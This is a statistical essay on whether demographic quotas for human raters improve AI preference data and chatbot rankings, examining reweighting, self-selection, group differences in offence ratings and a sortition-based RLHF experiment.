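Reweighting increases the chance error, since much of the result now depends on the 200 raters in the smaller group. By Kalton and colleagues' formula for unequal weights, the reweighted panel of 1,000 is about as precise as 640 people drawn at random, so its standard error is about 2 points instead of 1.6. That is much better than leaving a bias of 3.6 points, and on a platform where one group is slow to volunteer, reweighting may be more practical than waiting to fill a quota.

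Reweighting needs enough people in every group. If only ten of the 1,000 raters came from the smaller group, each would count as 50 raters, and a few odd choices could decide the result. If none did, there would be nothing to reweight. A developer could therefore set loose minimum numbers for the main groups and correct the remaining imbalance by reweighting. There is a statistical reason to know who is on the panel and to correct a bad mix, but not to fill every one of Prolific's 50 cells exactly.

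### Noise in single ratings

Ratings vary partly because individual raters are inconsistent. Someone who picks response A today might pick B next week because they are tired, misread a sentence, or find the two about equally good. This noise is unrelated to the rater's group, but it adds to the total variance and so lowers R².

Suppose the total variance in ratings is 100 units, of which 1 lies between demographic groups, 39 come from stable differences between individuals within groups, and 60 are noise. The measured R² is 1/100, or 1 per cent. Without the noise, 40 units would remain, and the groups would account for 1/40 of them, or 2.5 per cent. A finding that demographics explain 1 per cent of the variance in ratings therefore understates their share of people's lasting disagreement.

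This correction leaves the bound on composition bias unchanged, because noise makes σ larger and √R² smaller by the same factor. Defenders of quotas therefore can't also use it to claim a larger bias. For an evenly split choice with a total variance of 2,500, an R² of 1 per cent gives a between-group variance of 25. Without the noise, the total variance would be 1,000 and R² would be 2.5 per cent, which again gives 25. The groups' averages are equally far apart in both cases, so the 80/20 panel is still off by 3 points.

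The 60 per cent figure is an assumption here, because Prolific has not run the repeat test that would measure it for HUMAINE. Noise would also make ratings harder to predict from any information about the rater, so it can't explain why past ratings predicted people's judgements so much better than their demographic traits did in the data on toxicity and hate speech.

### Self-selection within groups

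So far the example has assumed that volunteers resemble the rest of their group. Let v_g be the average among the members of group g who volunteer. Apart from luck, the panel's error is then

$$\text{error}=\sum_g (q_g-p_g)\,\bar{y}_g+\sum_g q_g(v_g-\bar{y}_g)$$

Quotas make the panel shares equal to the population shares, which reduces the first sum to zero. They don't remove the difference between volunteers and other people, which is in the second sum. If support for A is four points higher among volunteers in both groups than among their peers, it is 58 and 46 per cent among the volunteers. A perfectly balanced panel will then give A 52 per cent, so B loses again even though the population prefers it.

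Quotas can even increase the error. Suppose that volunteers from the first group are typical of it, with 54 per cent preferring A, but that 60 per cent of the second group's few volunteers prefer A, compared with 42 per cent of that group as a whole. The 80/20 panel would put A at 55.2 per cent. Filling the quotas would bring in more of these atypical volunteers and raise the figure to 57 per cent, further from the true 48.

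Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009), in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response*, distinguish balance on a named trait from a much stronger condition, in which everyone is equally likely to respond and one person's response doesn't depend on another's. Researchers can check balance on age by comparing response rates between age groups, but they can't check the stronger condition because they see only once whether each person responds, and can't tell from that how likely the person was to respond. A developer who reports a perfect match on age, sex and ethnicity has therefore shown only that the panel is balanced on those traits.

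Recruiting more people doesn't necessarily help either. Schouten and colleagues describe a 1998 Dutch survey whose response rate rose from 47 per cent after one month to 60 per cent after two. According to official registers, 15.0 per cent of the people sampled had at least one parent born abroad. Among respondents, the share was 12.9 per cent after the first month and 12.5 per cent after the second, slightly further from the full sample's figure.

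Vaccination surveys show how large the remaining error can be, because official records give the true figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compares 34 German surveys with the official COVID-19 vaccination rate for people aged 18 to 59. Twenty-nine missed by more than chance error could readily explain, and the median miss was 9.8 points. Of those 29, 24 overestimated the rate, so averaging the surveys would not have removed the error. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys in India over four months in 2021. The survey with a median of 25,000 respondents overstated vaccination by 37 points on average, even after weighting, while the one with a median of 2,700 was off by 14.

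These errors probably overstate the danger for rater panels. People who answer a health survey may differ from others in their trust in institutions, which also affects whether they get vaccinated. It is less obvious why people who sign up to test chatbots would prefer a different answer to a question about cooking, though it is easier to imagine their preferences differing on offensive language or advice about AI itself. But there is no official record of which response the public prefers, so a developer can't measure the error as the vaccination researchers did.

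Some volunteer pools have no composition bias for a quota to remove. If men and women already sign up in the right proportions, the first sum in the formula is zero for sex. A developer can compare the pool with census figures before paying for quotas and use the bound to see whether the gap matters. Other pools are badly skewed, such as the first recruits for Community Alignment in India, 69 per cent of whom were men. If the target had been half men and half women, and sex had explained 1 per cent of the variance in an evenly split choice, that mix would have biased the result by about 1.9 points.

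### Groups outside the quotas

Benadè, Gölz and Procaccia (2019), in *No Stratification Without Representation*, prove that under certain conditions a quota on age and sex can hardly distort a panel on other traits, such as tolerance of offensive language. They studied sortition for citizens' panels, where an organiser divides the population into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and draws people at random from each. Their theorem applies to any other group M, including one the organiser knows nothing about.

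The organiser first has to decide how many places each stratum gets, but a stratum's exact share may be a fraction, such as 2.4 places. Benadè and colleagues propose a method called block rounding. The organiser treats the population as a line, with one stratum after another, and cuts it into equal blocks, one for each place on the panel. If a block lies within one stratum, that stratum gets the place. If it covers parts of two strata, the organiser picks one by lottery, with chances proportional to how much of the block each covers. Everyone in the population then has the same chance of selection.

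For a population of N and a panel of n, the theorem states that

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{stratified}}(M)\le\frac{N-1}{N-n}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\text{random}}(M)$$

where each side refers to the variance in the number of panel members who belong to M. For the Irish Citizens' Assembly, which had 99 members, the factor is about 1.00003. Stratifying on age and sex would therefore leave the number of members tolerant of offensive language, or opposed to abortion, about as predictable as a simple lottery would, or more so.

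Stratifying makes the number of panel members from M more predictable if M is spread unevenly across the strata. In one of Benadè and colleagues' examples, an organiser draws 20 people from 500 women and 500 men, and 90 per cent of the women and 10 per cent of the men hold a certain opinion. The number of panel members with that opinion has a standard deviation of about 2.2 in a simple lottery and about 1.3 when ten places are reserved for each sex. Apart from the effects of rounding and of drawing without replacement, stratifying again reduces the variance by a proportion equal to R², which here measures how well the strata predict membership of M.

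Benadè and colleagues tested this with panels of 50 drawn from respondents to an American social survey. When they formed strata at random from 14 features, including religion and party affiliation, most panels were about as good as a simple random panel with one extra member. One of the researchers also designed strata by hand after seeing answers to five other attitude questions, and for several attitudes the gain was equivalent to more than four extra members. Strata based on gender and race helped less and slightly increased the variance for one attitude. The larger gains are not evidence for matching on age, sex and ethnicity, because a standard quota does not include party affiliation or known attitudes.

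Rater panels usually break the theorem's conditions. Each stratum's proportional share must be at least one place, so that no block covers more than two strata. In a panel of 300, a stratum containing one person in a thousand has a share of only 0.3 places, so the organiser would have to merge it with another. The strata must also divide the population into separate cells, so the theorem doesn't cover separate quotas for age, sex and education that don't fix the number of people in each combination. Other ways of rounding can add far more variance than block rounding does.

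The most serious difficulty is that the theorem requires everybody to have the same chance of selection, and people who never sign up to a recruitment platform have none. If few sensitive people sign up, a quota panel can be far too tolerant of offensive language without contradicting the theorem. Citizens' panels have a milder version of this problem when people decline an invitation, and Benadè and colleagues leave open what guarantees are possible in that case. They suggest replacing anyone who refuses with the most similar person available. This keeps the panel's mix of recorded traits, but the panel still includes only people who were willing to take part.

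## Differences between groups on particular items

A group can disagree sharply with everyone else about some responses and still have the same average rating overall. Defenders of quotas therefore reply that demographic traits may matter a great deal for particular responses even if they explain little of the variation across a whole dataset. Good evidence supports this for a few groups and topics, though many published differences are too small or too noisy to rely on.

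### Two responses, opposite differences

Suppose half the population is over 55 and raters score two responses from 1 to 100. One response offers a bereaved user a prayer, and the other swears at a friend's rude landlord.

| | Raters over 55 | Raters under 55 | Balanced panel | Panel with 80% over 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response with a prayer | 65 | 55 | 60 | 63 |
| Response with swearing | 55 | 65 | 60 | 57 |
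| Average of the two | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Older raters score the prayer 10 points higher than younger raters and the swearing 10 points lower. The two differences cancel, so age explains none of the variance in the pooled scores. For each response taken alone, age explains about 6 per cent of the variance if scores within each age group have a standard deviation of 20 points.

The skewed panel gets the overall average right, but it rates the prayer 3 points too high and the swearing 3 points too low. These errors would not matter to a developer who only wanted the average, but a reward model learns from ratings of individual responses. If trained on this panel's ratings, it would learn to score the prayer 6 points above the swearing, even though the population likes them equally.

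Statisticians call this pattern a group-by-item interaction. It is the part of a group's average on an item that neither the group's general leniency nor the item's general popularity accounts for:

$$\gamma_{gi}=\bar{y}_{gi}-\bar{y}_g-\bar{y}_i+\bar{y}$$

Here ȳ_gi is group g's average on item i, ȳ_g is the group's average over all items, ȳ_i is all raters' average on that item, and ȳ is the overall average. For older raters and the prayer, the interaction is 65 − 60 − 60 + 60, or 5 points.

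When people choose between chatbots, every difference between groups is an interaction between group and chatbot. One chatbot's win is another's loss, so if each chatbot meets every other equally often, the average win rate is 50 per cent in every group. Young people can therefore differ from older people only by preferring some chatbots more and others less.

This reply works better against averages, such as Taubenfeld and colleagues' support rates over hundreds of dilemmas, than against the prediction experiments. Orlikowski and colleagues and Sorensen and colleagues gave their language models the text and the rater's traits together, so a model could have learned that older raters mind swearing and applied this to new texts. Traits still hardly improved predictions for toxicity and hate speech. Any interactions between traits and texts in those datasets must have been small, or too irregular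 for the models to learn.

### Testing for such patterns

The obvious test, comparing two groups on each item and listing the items with large gaps, requires far more raters than most projects have. With 20 raters from each group and a response that splits people evenly, the gap between the groups has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so a real ten-point difference could not be reliably distinguished from chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, a researcher would need about 390 raters from each group for that one response. Testing many items also produces false alarms. At the usual 5 per cent level, a test on 1,000 items would flag about 50 of them even if the groups agreed on everything.

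Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, get around the shortage of raters by combining evidence from many items. They first measure how far members of a group agree with one another. One of their measures is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement that chance would produce. It is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when they agree no more than chance would lead one to expect. The researchers then make the same calculation for pairs of raters with one person inside the group and one outside it. The group association index is the ratio of the two:

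$$\text{GAI}=\frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement between the group and everyone else}}$$

An index of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with one another. Above 1, the group has something of a shared view. Because the comparison runs item by item, the index can detect a group whose differences cancel in the average. (It needs a dataset in which people broadly agree on many other items. With only the prayer and the swearing, agreement between the age groups would be negative and the ratio would mean nothing.)

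Prabhakaran and colleagues use a permutation test to check whether an index of, say, 1.1 could be due to chance. They leave each person's ratings as they are but shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters, recalculate the index, and repeat this many times. If 2 in 100 shuffles produce an index higher than the real one, the p-value is 0.02. Standard tests assume that every rating is independent, which is false when one harsh person has rated 50 items. The permutation test avoids this assumption by keeping each person's ratings together.

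A study that tests dozens of groups also has to correct for the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With m tests, it finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/m, and counts the results with the k smallest p-values as significant. On average, no more than about 5 per cent of the significant results should then be false. Prabhakaran and colleagues report results both with and without the correction, since some statisticians think that it causes researchers to miss real differences.

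They also suggest that developers take the highest index among each trait's groups and give priority in recruitment to the traits that score highest for the task. A developer who did this on a pilot panel might set quotas on one trait for offensive language and on another for cooking advice, or set none at all.

### Chatbot rankings by group

Petrova and colleagues calculated separate HUMAINE rankings of 28 chatbots for demographic groups among 23,404 participants. On average, a chatbot's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity.

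The most striking case is Mistral's Magistral Medium, which ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. In Britain it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better among older people, ranking first with them in both countries. A leaderboard based on young volunteers could therefore have a different winner from one based on the whole population.

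Prolific later compared 51 chatbots and reported that their rankings differed between countries. On average across demographic groups, DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship ranked three to four places higher in the United States than in Britain, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models ranked three to four places higher in Britain. Prolific attributes this to American raters preferring substance and British raters preferring style. A quota on age, sex and ethnicity within one country would not correct for this difference, so a developer also has to decide how many people to recruit from each country.

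These shifts come from the same project in which Prolific found that demographics poorly predict how any one person judges. Prolific attributes the shifts to slight preferences, which change a group's win rate when thousands of people share them. In the middle of the leaderboard, where neighbouring chatbots are nearly tied, a small change in win rate moves a chatbot several places.

A group difference that explains little of the variance can still change a ranking. Suppose a chatbot wins 52 per cent of its American comparisons and 48 per cent of its British ones. With equal numbers of votes from each country, nationality explains 4/2,500, or 0.16 per cent, of the variance in whether it wins. If neighbouring chatbots in the ranking are one percentage point apart, it ranks about four places higher in the United States than in Britain, although those four places amount to only four extra wins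 in every hundred comparisons. If a developer uses the ranking to decide which chatbot to release, the shift could change its choice, but most users would hardly notice the difference.

Chance error also changes chatbots' ranks. In Petrova and colleagues' data, each demographic group made only about 130 to 190 comparisons for each chatbot. With that many comparisons, a win rate has a standard error of about four percentage points. If the win rates of chatbots with adjacent ranks were one point apart, chance alone would shift a typical chatbot by about three places, as much as the shift reported for age.

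The published shifts should be less noisy than that, because the researchers estimated all the groups together with a statistical model that pulls each group's scores towards the overall scores. The shift for age is also larger than those for ethnicity and politics, which were estimated the same way. Even if those two shifts were entirely noise, the shift for age would exceed them by more than one place. This comparison is rough, because the model adjusts scores less for a trait that appears to matter more, which leaves more noise in them. But Petrova and colleagues give no margin of error for the shifts, and they describe many of the lower-ranked chatbots as statistically indistinguishable, so their paper doesn't show how many individual shifts are real. The fall of a leading chatbot in both countries is better evidence of a real difference than a move from 17th to 20th.

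Repeatedly shuffling the participants' ages and refitting the model would show how often an average shift of 2.8 places or more arises by chance. Outsiders could run this permutation test because Petrova and colleagues have released the votes. Prolific's current leaderboard instead groups chatbots into statistical tiers, which discourages readers from making much of small differences in rank.

The model also adds together separate effects for age, ethnicity and politics, so it would miss a preference peculiar to, say, young Black conservatives. Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption by looking at how often people declared a tie. Among Britons, the tie rate for one combination of ethnicity and politics differed by 8.5 points from what the separate effects implied. But some combinations had very few observations, such as Black supporters of Reform UK, with 26.

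### Opposed majorities

A change in rank doesn't show that two groups would choose different winners in a direct contest. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of chatbots on which groups' majorities disagreed. They used 37,109 votes from LMArena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, and grouped voters by the language of their prompts because the site records no demographic traits. They measured the chance that two groups, drawn at random in proportion to their number of votes, prefer different chatbots in a pair. For the five most divided pairs, that chance was between 42 and 47 per cent.

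These figures are less dramatic than they sound, because the measure depends only on which model each group's majority preferred. A majority of one vote counts as much as a large one. The measure also cannot exceed 50 per cent when every group has a preference. In the most divided pair, 54 votes came from English prompts, and the majority of them favoured Claude Opus 4. The Chinese, Polish and Russian majorities favoured Gemini 2.0 Flash, but those groups had only 5, 17 and 10 votes respectively. The chance of drawing two votes from groups with opposite preferences is therefore 2 × 54/86 × 32/86, or 47 per cent.

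Khalaf and colleagues compared 23 chatbots, which makes 253 pairs, and English stood alone in four of the five most divided pairs. Luck could easily produce this. If two chatbots were equally popular in all four languages, English would still end up alone on one side about one time in eight, so about 32 evenly matched pairs would be enough to produce four such cases by chance. Even real differences between languages need not reflect different tastes, because a chatbot may write worse Polish than English.

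Their main experiment provides better evidence, because they checked its results on votes they had set aside. They replaced the single ranking with a maximal lottery, which assigns probabilities to chatbots so that one drawn from the lottery wins at least half the time, on average, against any rival. On LMArena, the ordinary lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A version designed to protect the worst-served language group spread its weight over four chatbots, and this raised that group's win rate on the votes set aside. The same method helped the worst-served ethnic group in HUMAINE. If group differences were pure noise, there would be little reason to expect that designing for them on one set of votes would help on another. This evidence falls short of proof, because spreading the weight over several good chatbots also protects against ordinary estimation errors.

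### Ratings of offence and harm

Researchers have looked hardest for differences between groups in ratings of offensive and harmful content. An early example is POPQUORN, a dataset that Pei and Jurgens described in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023). It contains 45,000 judgements by 1,484 Americans, recruited to match the population on sex, age and race. For one task, 262 people rated how offensive Reddit comments were on a five-point scale. Black raters scored the same comments 0.29 points higher on average than white raters did, and people aged 60 to 64 scored them 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults did. Men and women did not differ significantly.

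The analysis estimated one average difference for each group across all the comments, so it would have missed the prayer-and-swearing pattern. But differences did change direction between tasks. Black raters tended to find the same comments more offensive than other groups did and the same emails more polite, so they were not stricter raters in general. The published margins of error are probably too narrow, because each person rated about 50 comments and the analysis adjusted for the comment but not for the person.

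POPQUORN averaged 8.7 ratings per comment, too few to show much about any single comment. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes two collections with many more ratings per item. For DICES-350, researchers recruited 123 Americans, in roughly equal numbers from 12 combinations of age and ethnicity, who all judged the same 350 chatbot conversations on 16 safety criteria. The published analysis has 104 ratings per conversation. DICES-990 used 173 raters in the United States and India, with 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations.

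Even 104 raters are too few to compare groups precisely on one conversation. If they are split evenly among four ethnic groups, each group has 26 people, and the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Pooling the ratings across conversations can reveal more. According to Prabhakaran and colleagues, Homan and colleagues (2023) found that safety ratings differed little by ethnicity or gender alone but differed between combinations of the two.

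In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) designed a newer dataset, DIVE, around such combinations. They crossed two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups to make 30 cells, and recruited 23 to 25 people for each through Prolific. They kept 637 raters after removing careless ones. Each rater saw about 50 of 1,000 AI-generated images, along with the prompts used to generate them, and scored how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

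Differences between groups are given here as the chance that a rater from one group gives a higher score than a rater from another, where 50 per cent means no difference. When raters judged what they would find harmful themselves, the chance was 57 per cent for Black raters compared with white raters, 55 per cent for women compared with men, and 50.3 per cent for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. The gaps were smaller when raters judged what others would find harmful, at 53 per cent for Black raters compared with white raters and 52 per cent for women compared with men.

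If scores followed a bell curve, the 57 per cent would correspond to an R² of about 0.015 and the 55 per cent to about 0.008. Rastogi and colleagues call demographics a "crucial proxy" for different viewpoints, but the average differences they found are about as small as a sceptic would expect. They also chose the images from a larger collection, favouring those on which earlier raters were most evenly split, so a random sample would probably show less disagreement.

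The group association index offers defenders of quotas stronger evidence. Rastogi and colleagues calculated it for 41 groups, ranging from all women to young Black raters. Before correction for multiple comparisons, twelve groups had an index significantly different from 1, when about two would be expected by chance. Three remained significant after correction: Black raters as a whole (1.12), Black raters aged 28 to 43 (1.30) and Black raters aged 18 to 27 (1.39). The index for Black raters aged 44 and over was 1.06, which was not significant. A quota on ethnicity alone could therefore be filled mostly with older Black raters and include few or none of the youngest, whose views were the most distinctive.

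An index of 1.39 still leaves plenty of disagreement within the group. Agreement in the whole dataset was 0.24. If young Black raters agreed with raters outside the group at about that level, they would agree with one another at about 0.33, still far from 1, which would mean complete agreement.

DIVE doesn't identify which images divide people, either. Each image received about 32 ratings, around six from Black raters and six from white ones. For a yes-or-no judgement of harm, the gap between the two groups on one image would have a standard error of about 28 percentage points. The dataset can support the claim that young Black raters tend to see harm in the same images as one another, but it has too few ratings per image to identify those images. A developer would need to know which images they are to correct particular ratings.

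### Do the differences replicate?

A sceptic can object that researchers find some demographic difference in almost every dataset but rarely the same one. In the broadest test, *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2025) collected about 220,000 human ratings of offensive or hateful language from five datasets, including POPQUORN, and had three language models rate the same texts. They correlated each model's ratings with the average ratings of each ethnic group and gender, then tested whether the correlations differed between groups.

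The models matched white raters better than Black raters in all five datasets, and no other difference appeared in all five. GPT-4o mini's correlation was 0.80 with white raters and 0.72 with Black raters in the dataset with the most Black raters, and 0.67 and 0.42 in POPQUORN. The models tended to match women better than men in four datasets, but the reverse was true in the fifth. Whether they matched Hispanic raters better than white raters also depended on the dataset.

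Even the consistent difference is partly due to group size. In POPQUORN, a typical comment had about seven white raters but only one or two Black raters. Averages of fewer ratings are noisier, which lowers the correlation even when a model matches both groups' views equally well. Pei and Jurgens report an agreement of 0.29 between individual raters. Given that figure, the standard formula for the reliability of averages implies that a model that correlates at 0.67 with the average of seven white raters would correlate at about 0.42 with a single Black rater, or 0.52 with the average of two. This added noise could explain most or possibly all of the POPQUORN gap.

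Alipour and colleagues also checked how often the model gave exactly the same rating as each individual rater, which avoids the problem with averages. The ratings matched about 60 per cent of the time. After they adjusted for other factors, the model was still less likely to match Black raters than white ones, by about three percentage points at that base rate. By this test, the difference is real but much smaller than the correlations suggest.

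Those other factors included how much people disagreed about the text, how readily the rater took offence compared with others who rated it, and how closely the rater agreed with their own group. Adding them and the rating itself raised the share of variation explained (a version of R² for yes-or-no outcomes) from 0.015 to 0.213. Most of the improvement probably came from disagreement about the text and from the rating, which had by far the largest coefficients. Readiness to take offence is an odd thing to adjust for, since a group may differ from others because its members take offence more readily. Even so, the differences by gender and between Black and white raters grew after the adjustment. Alipour and colleagues conclude that the confounders only partly explain the inconsistencies between datasets.

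The study also compares each group's ratings with a model's rather than with each other's. If the model's ratings fall halfway between those of two groups, it matches both equally well, however far apart the groups are. So a gap between how well the model matches men and how well it matches women may fail to replicate even if men and women disagree in the same way in every dataset. Alipour and colleagues also left out age, so their results don't count against the main finding from HUMAINE.

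The best-supported difference is between Black and white raters' judgments of offence and harm. It appears in POPQUORN, in the individual matches across the five datasets and, independently of both, in DIVE. The evidence for a gender difference is much weaker, with a modest difference in DIVE and none in POPQUORN. Age and country appear to matter for rankings of chatbots, but that evidence comes from one company's project and lacks margins of error. These findings support balancing some panels on some traits, but they don't justify filling the same 50 cells of age, sex and ethnicity for every task.

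A proportional quota for Black raters would have little effect on a panel's average ratings. In a population that is 13 per cent Black, a panel with no Black raters would misjudge the average offensiveness of POPQUORN's comments by only about 0.04 points on the five-point scale. Even on a comment where Black raters and other raters were a whole point apart, the error would be 0.13. A developer who wants to know what Black raters find offensive has to oversample them and look at their ratings separately.

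## What happens to a model when the panel's composition changes

Differences between raters affect users only through the chatbot that a developer trains or chooses, so some researchers have varied who is on the panel and measured the outcome. Different panels led to different outcomes, but these experiments don't show how much of the difference came from demographics rather than from chance or details of the training.

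### Panels that choose a chatbot

Kirk and colleagues collected the PRISM data in late 2023 from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They recruited about 300 of these people in Britain and a similar number in the United States, matching each group to its country's census on age, gender and ethnicity. The 21 chatbots in the study are out of date, but the tests are still informative because they compare panels rather than chatbots.

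To test how much a ranking depends on who happens to take part, researchers drew 100 people at random from 1,246 participants, ranked the chatbots by those people's ratings, and repeated this 1,000 times. The rankings varied so much between draws that they barely separated the top ten chatbots. With 100 people, participants compared any two chatbots only about 14 times, so each win rate had a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

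The same noise affects the differences that Kirk and colleagues found between regions. One of Mistral's models ranked seven places higher among Africans than overall, and a small Llama model ranked seven places lower among Asians, but PRISM had only 118 participants in Africa and 60 in Asia. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans, a more credible finding because it is based on more than 300 people.

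Participants in PRISM also wrote their own prompts, so people from different groups were partly rating different conversations. Older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region did. The topic alone could move a chatbot several places in the rankings. The model Zephyr did well on controversial subjects and badly when people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Changing the panel in a project like PRISM therefore changes the topics in the data as well as whose tastes they record. The topics would not change if the developer supplied the prompts.

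Kirk and colleagues also tested who ends up satisfied when different panels choose a chatbot. They let each panel pick the existing chatbot that its members rated highest on average, then measured how well the choice suited other people. Training a separate model on each panel's feedback would have been ideal, they write, but was beyond the scope of their paper. Some panels contained 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn from the whole American sample. Others contained 100 people who were all men, all white or all 45 or older.

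Larger mixed panels mostly chose better than smaller ones. Panels of men chose chatbots that suited the whole sample less well than those chosen by mixed panels, and panels drawn from one group tended to choose badly for people outside it. The British sample gave similar results. In the American sample, however, panels of 100 white people chose chatbots that suited the whole sample slightly better than those chosen by mixed panels, though they suited non-white people less well. This is surprising because a mixed panel estimates the average over everyone. White participants may have agreed with one another more, which would help 100 of them find the common favourite, or the result may be due to chance.

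The test was also biased against the single-group panels, because Kirk and colleagues used the same few hundred people to form the panels and to measure satisfaction. Even if men and women had identical tastes, the men's favourite chatbot could differ from the women's by chance in a sample of this size, and a panel of men would tend to pick the men's favourite. A mixed panel would still do better on women's satisfaction, because it would include some of the women whose ratings were later used to measure it. The researchers could have checked for this by splitting the sample into random halves and seeing how badly one half chose for the other. They do warn that their groups are small enough for the differences to be artefacts.

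The choice of panel could make only a limited difference, because many people will prefer a different chatbot whichever one a panel picks. Even the chatbot that suited Americans best was the top choice in only 45 per cent of the conversations in which it appeared, usually against three others.

### Training on a quota panel

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, from February 2026, comes closer to the ideal experiment. Its researchers used direct preference optimisation to train Llama models on the preferences of different selections of PRISM raters. They started from base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained as chatbots.

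The researchers turned the PRISM scores into pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They trained one model on the pairs from all 1,394 raters with usable data, a second on those from a panel of 145 raters chosen by lottery to match American adults on seven traits, and a third on those from the 230 people in PRISM's census-matched American subset. For a fourth model, they used every rater but weighted each one by their chance of being picked in the lottery for the 145-person panel, so people from scarce groups counted for more.

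The comparison used a constitution of 75 rules for chatbots that Huang and colleagues had compiled in 2023. About 1,000 American adults, broadly representative on age, gender, income and geography, had proposed the rules and voted on them. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each rule, 3,000 in all. The four trained models and the untrained base model answered every question, and GPT-5.2 ranked the five answers to each. It did this five times per question, with the answers in a new random order each time.

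For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the version trained on the quota panel beat the version trained on all raters 61.8 per cent of the time and the version trained on the American subset 57.6 per cent. The reweighted version beat the unweighted one only 52.0 per cent of the time.

For three model sizes, the table shows how many of its four rivals each version beat on average. The figures for how often training used each pair are calculated from the number of pairs and the length of training.

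| Training data | Raters | Pairs | Uses of each pair | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota panel | 145 | 5,737 | about 20 | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| American subset | 230 | 9,541 | about 12 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| All raters, reweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | about 2 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | about 2 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
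| None (base model) | – | – | – | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

The researchers conclude that making the collected preferences demographically representative helps a model better reflect the public's values, and that this effect grows with model size. The gap between the reweighted and unweighted versions grows from 0.04 to 0.08, and the gap between the quota panel and the American subset also grows. But the largest gap, between the quota panel and all raters, doesn't grow steadily. It rises from 0.49 to 0.56 and then falls to 0.53.

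### Why reweighting should have worked as well

The researchers themselves prove a result that makes the 61.8 per cent hard to attribute to representativeness. Let L_i(θ) be the average loss on rater i's pairs, which measures how badly a model with parameters θ fits that person's preferences. Let π_i be the chance that the lottery puts rater i on the panel S. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[\frac{1}{145}\sum_{i\in S}L_i(\theta)\right]=\frac{1}{145}\sum_i \pi_i\,L_i(\theta)$$

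The left side is the training objective for a quota panel, averaged over all the panels the lottery could have drawn. The right side is the training objective for the reweighted data. They are equal because rater i is on the panel with probability π_i and so contributes π_i L_i on average.

Both versions were therefore based, on average, on the same demographic mix. If that mix caused the benefit, reweighting should have produced most of it. Yet against the unweighted version, the reweighted version finished only 2.0 points above an even split, while the quota panel's version finished 11.8 points above. Drawing a single panel adds chance error, which would normally put the quota panel's version at a disadvantage. The uneven weights did not leave the reweighted version with less information, either. Because no rater's probability can exceed 1, the standard formula for unequal weights implies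 that the reweighted data were as informative as data from at least 145 equally weighted raters.

The proof concerns the average over panels, and a model can respond differently to a small dataset than to a large one, so the two trained models would not necessarily be identical. The researchers also rescaled the weights within each small batch of training pairs, which weakens their effect. The weight would cancel out in a batch of one pair, but with about 32 pairs in a batch, the rescaling seems unlikely to explain a gap of almost ten points.

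Even the 2.0 points may not be due to demographics. The reweighted version first gave every rater the same total influence, regardless of how many pairs they had produced, and then applied the demographic weights. In the unweighted version, someone with twice as many pairs had twice as much influence. A fairer comparison would have equalised the raters' influence in both versions and changed only the demographic weights.

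### Other explanations for the quota panel's win

The panel may have been a lucky draw. For the main comparison, the researchers drew one panel of 145 people and trained one model of each size on it. They give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60.2 to 63.4 per cent for the win rate against the version trained on all raters, but they calculated it by resampling the judge's rankings. The interval therefore measures the precision of GPT-5.2's verdict on these two models, not how much the win rate would vary between panels. A model trained on a different panel that met the same quotas might have won 55 or 68 per cent of the time. Repeating the result at three model sizes doesn't rule this out, because all three models learned from the same 145 people.

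Another possible cause is repetition. The researchers trained every version for the same number of steps, so versions with smaller datasets saw each example many more times. The versions trained on the fewest pairs did best at every model size, and the order in the table is what one would expect if repetition helped. Repetition could also hurt, since a model that sees the same examples 20 times may learn their quirks. But base models have to learn how to hold a conversation at all, and repeating a small set of examples might teach them that faster.

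The smallest model's results fit this explanation better than a demographic one. Training on feedback from all 1,394 raters raised the average number of rivals it beat only from 1.78 to 1.84, while training on feedback from 145 of those raters raised it to 2.33. If demographics were responsible, the full pool's feedback would have been almost useless for following American rules, even though feedback from a tenth of the pool was very useful. That is hard to reconcile with the weak link between demographic traits and choices that Sorensen and colleagues found in the same dataset.

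The smaller datasets had changed the model's parameters more, so the researchers checked whether this affected the results. They retrained the 8-billion-parameter versions for the quota panel and the American subset with fewer steps, until all the versions had moved about the same distance from the base model. The order stayed the same, and the quota panel's lead over the full pool shrank only from 0.53 to 0.50. This is good evidence that the size of the change did not cause the lead. But training still used each of the quota panel's pairs about 12 times, compared with two for the full pool, so repetition could have caused it.

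The researchers think the quota panel beat the American subset because of their selection algorithm, Leximin. Among all lotteries over panels that meet the quotas, Leximin picks one that makes the smallest chance any person has of being selected as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. It also gives people with the same recorded traits the same chance. The researchers suggest that this covers scarce viewpoints better and reduces the influence of individual quirks. But these are properties of the lottery, and once it has picked 145 people, their quirks count in full. The reweighted version used the same probabilities and had no comparable success.

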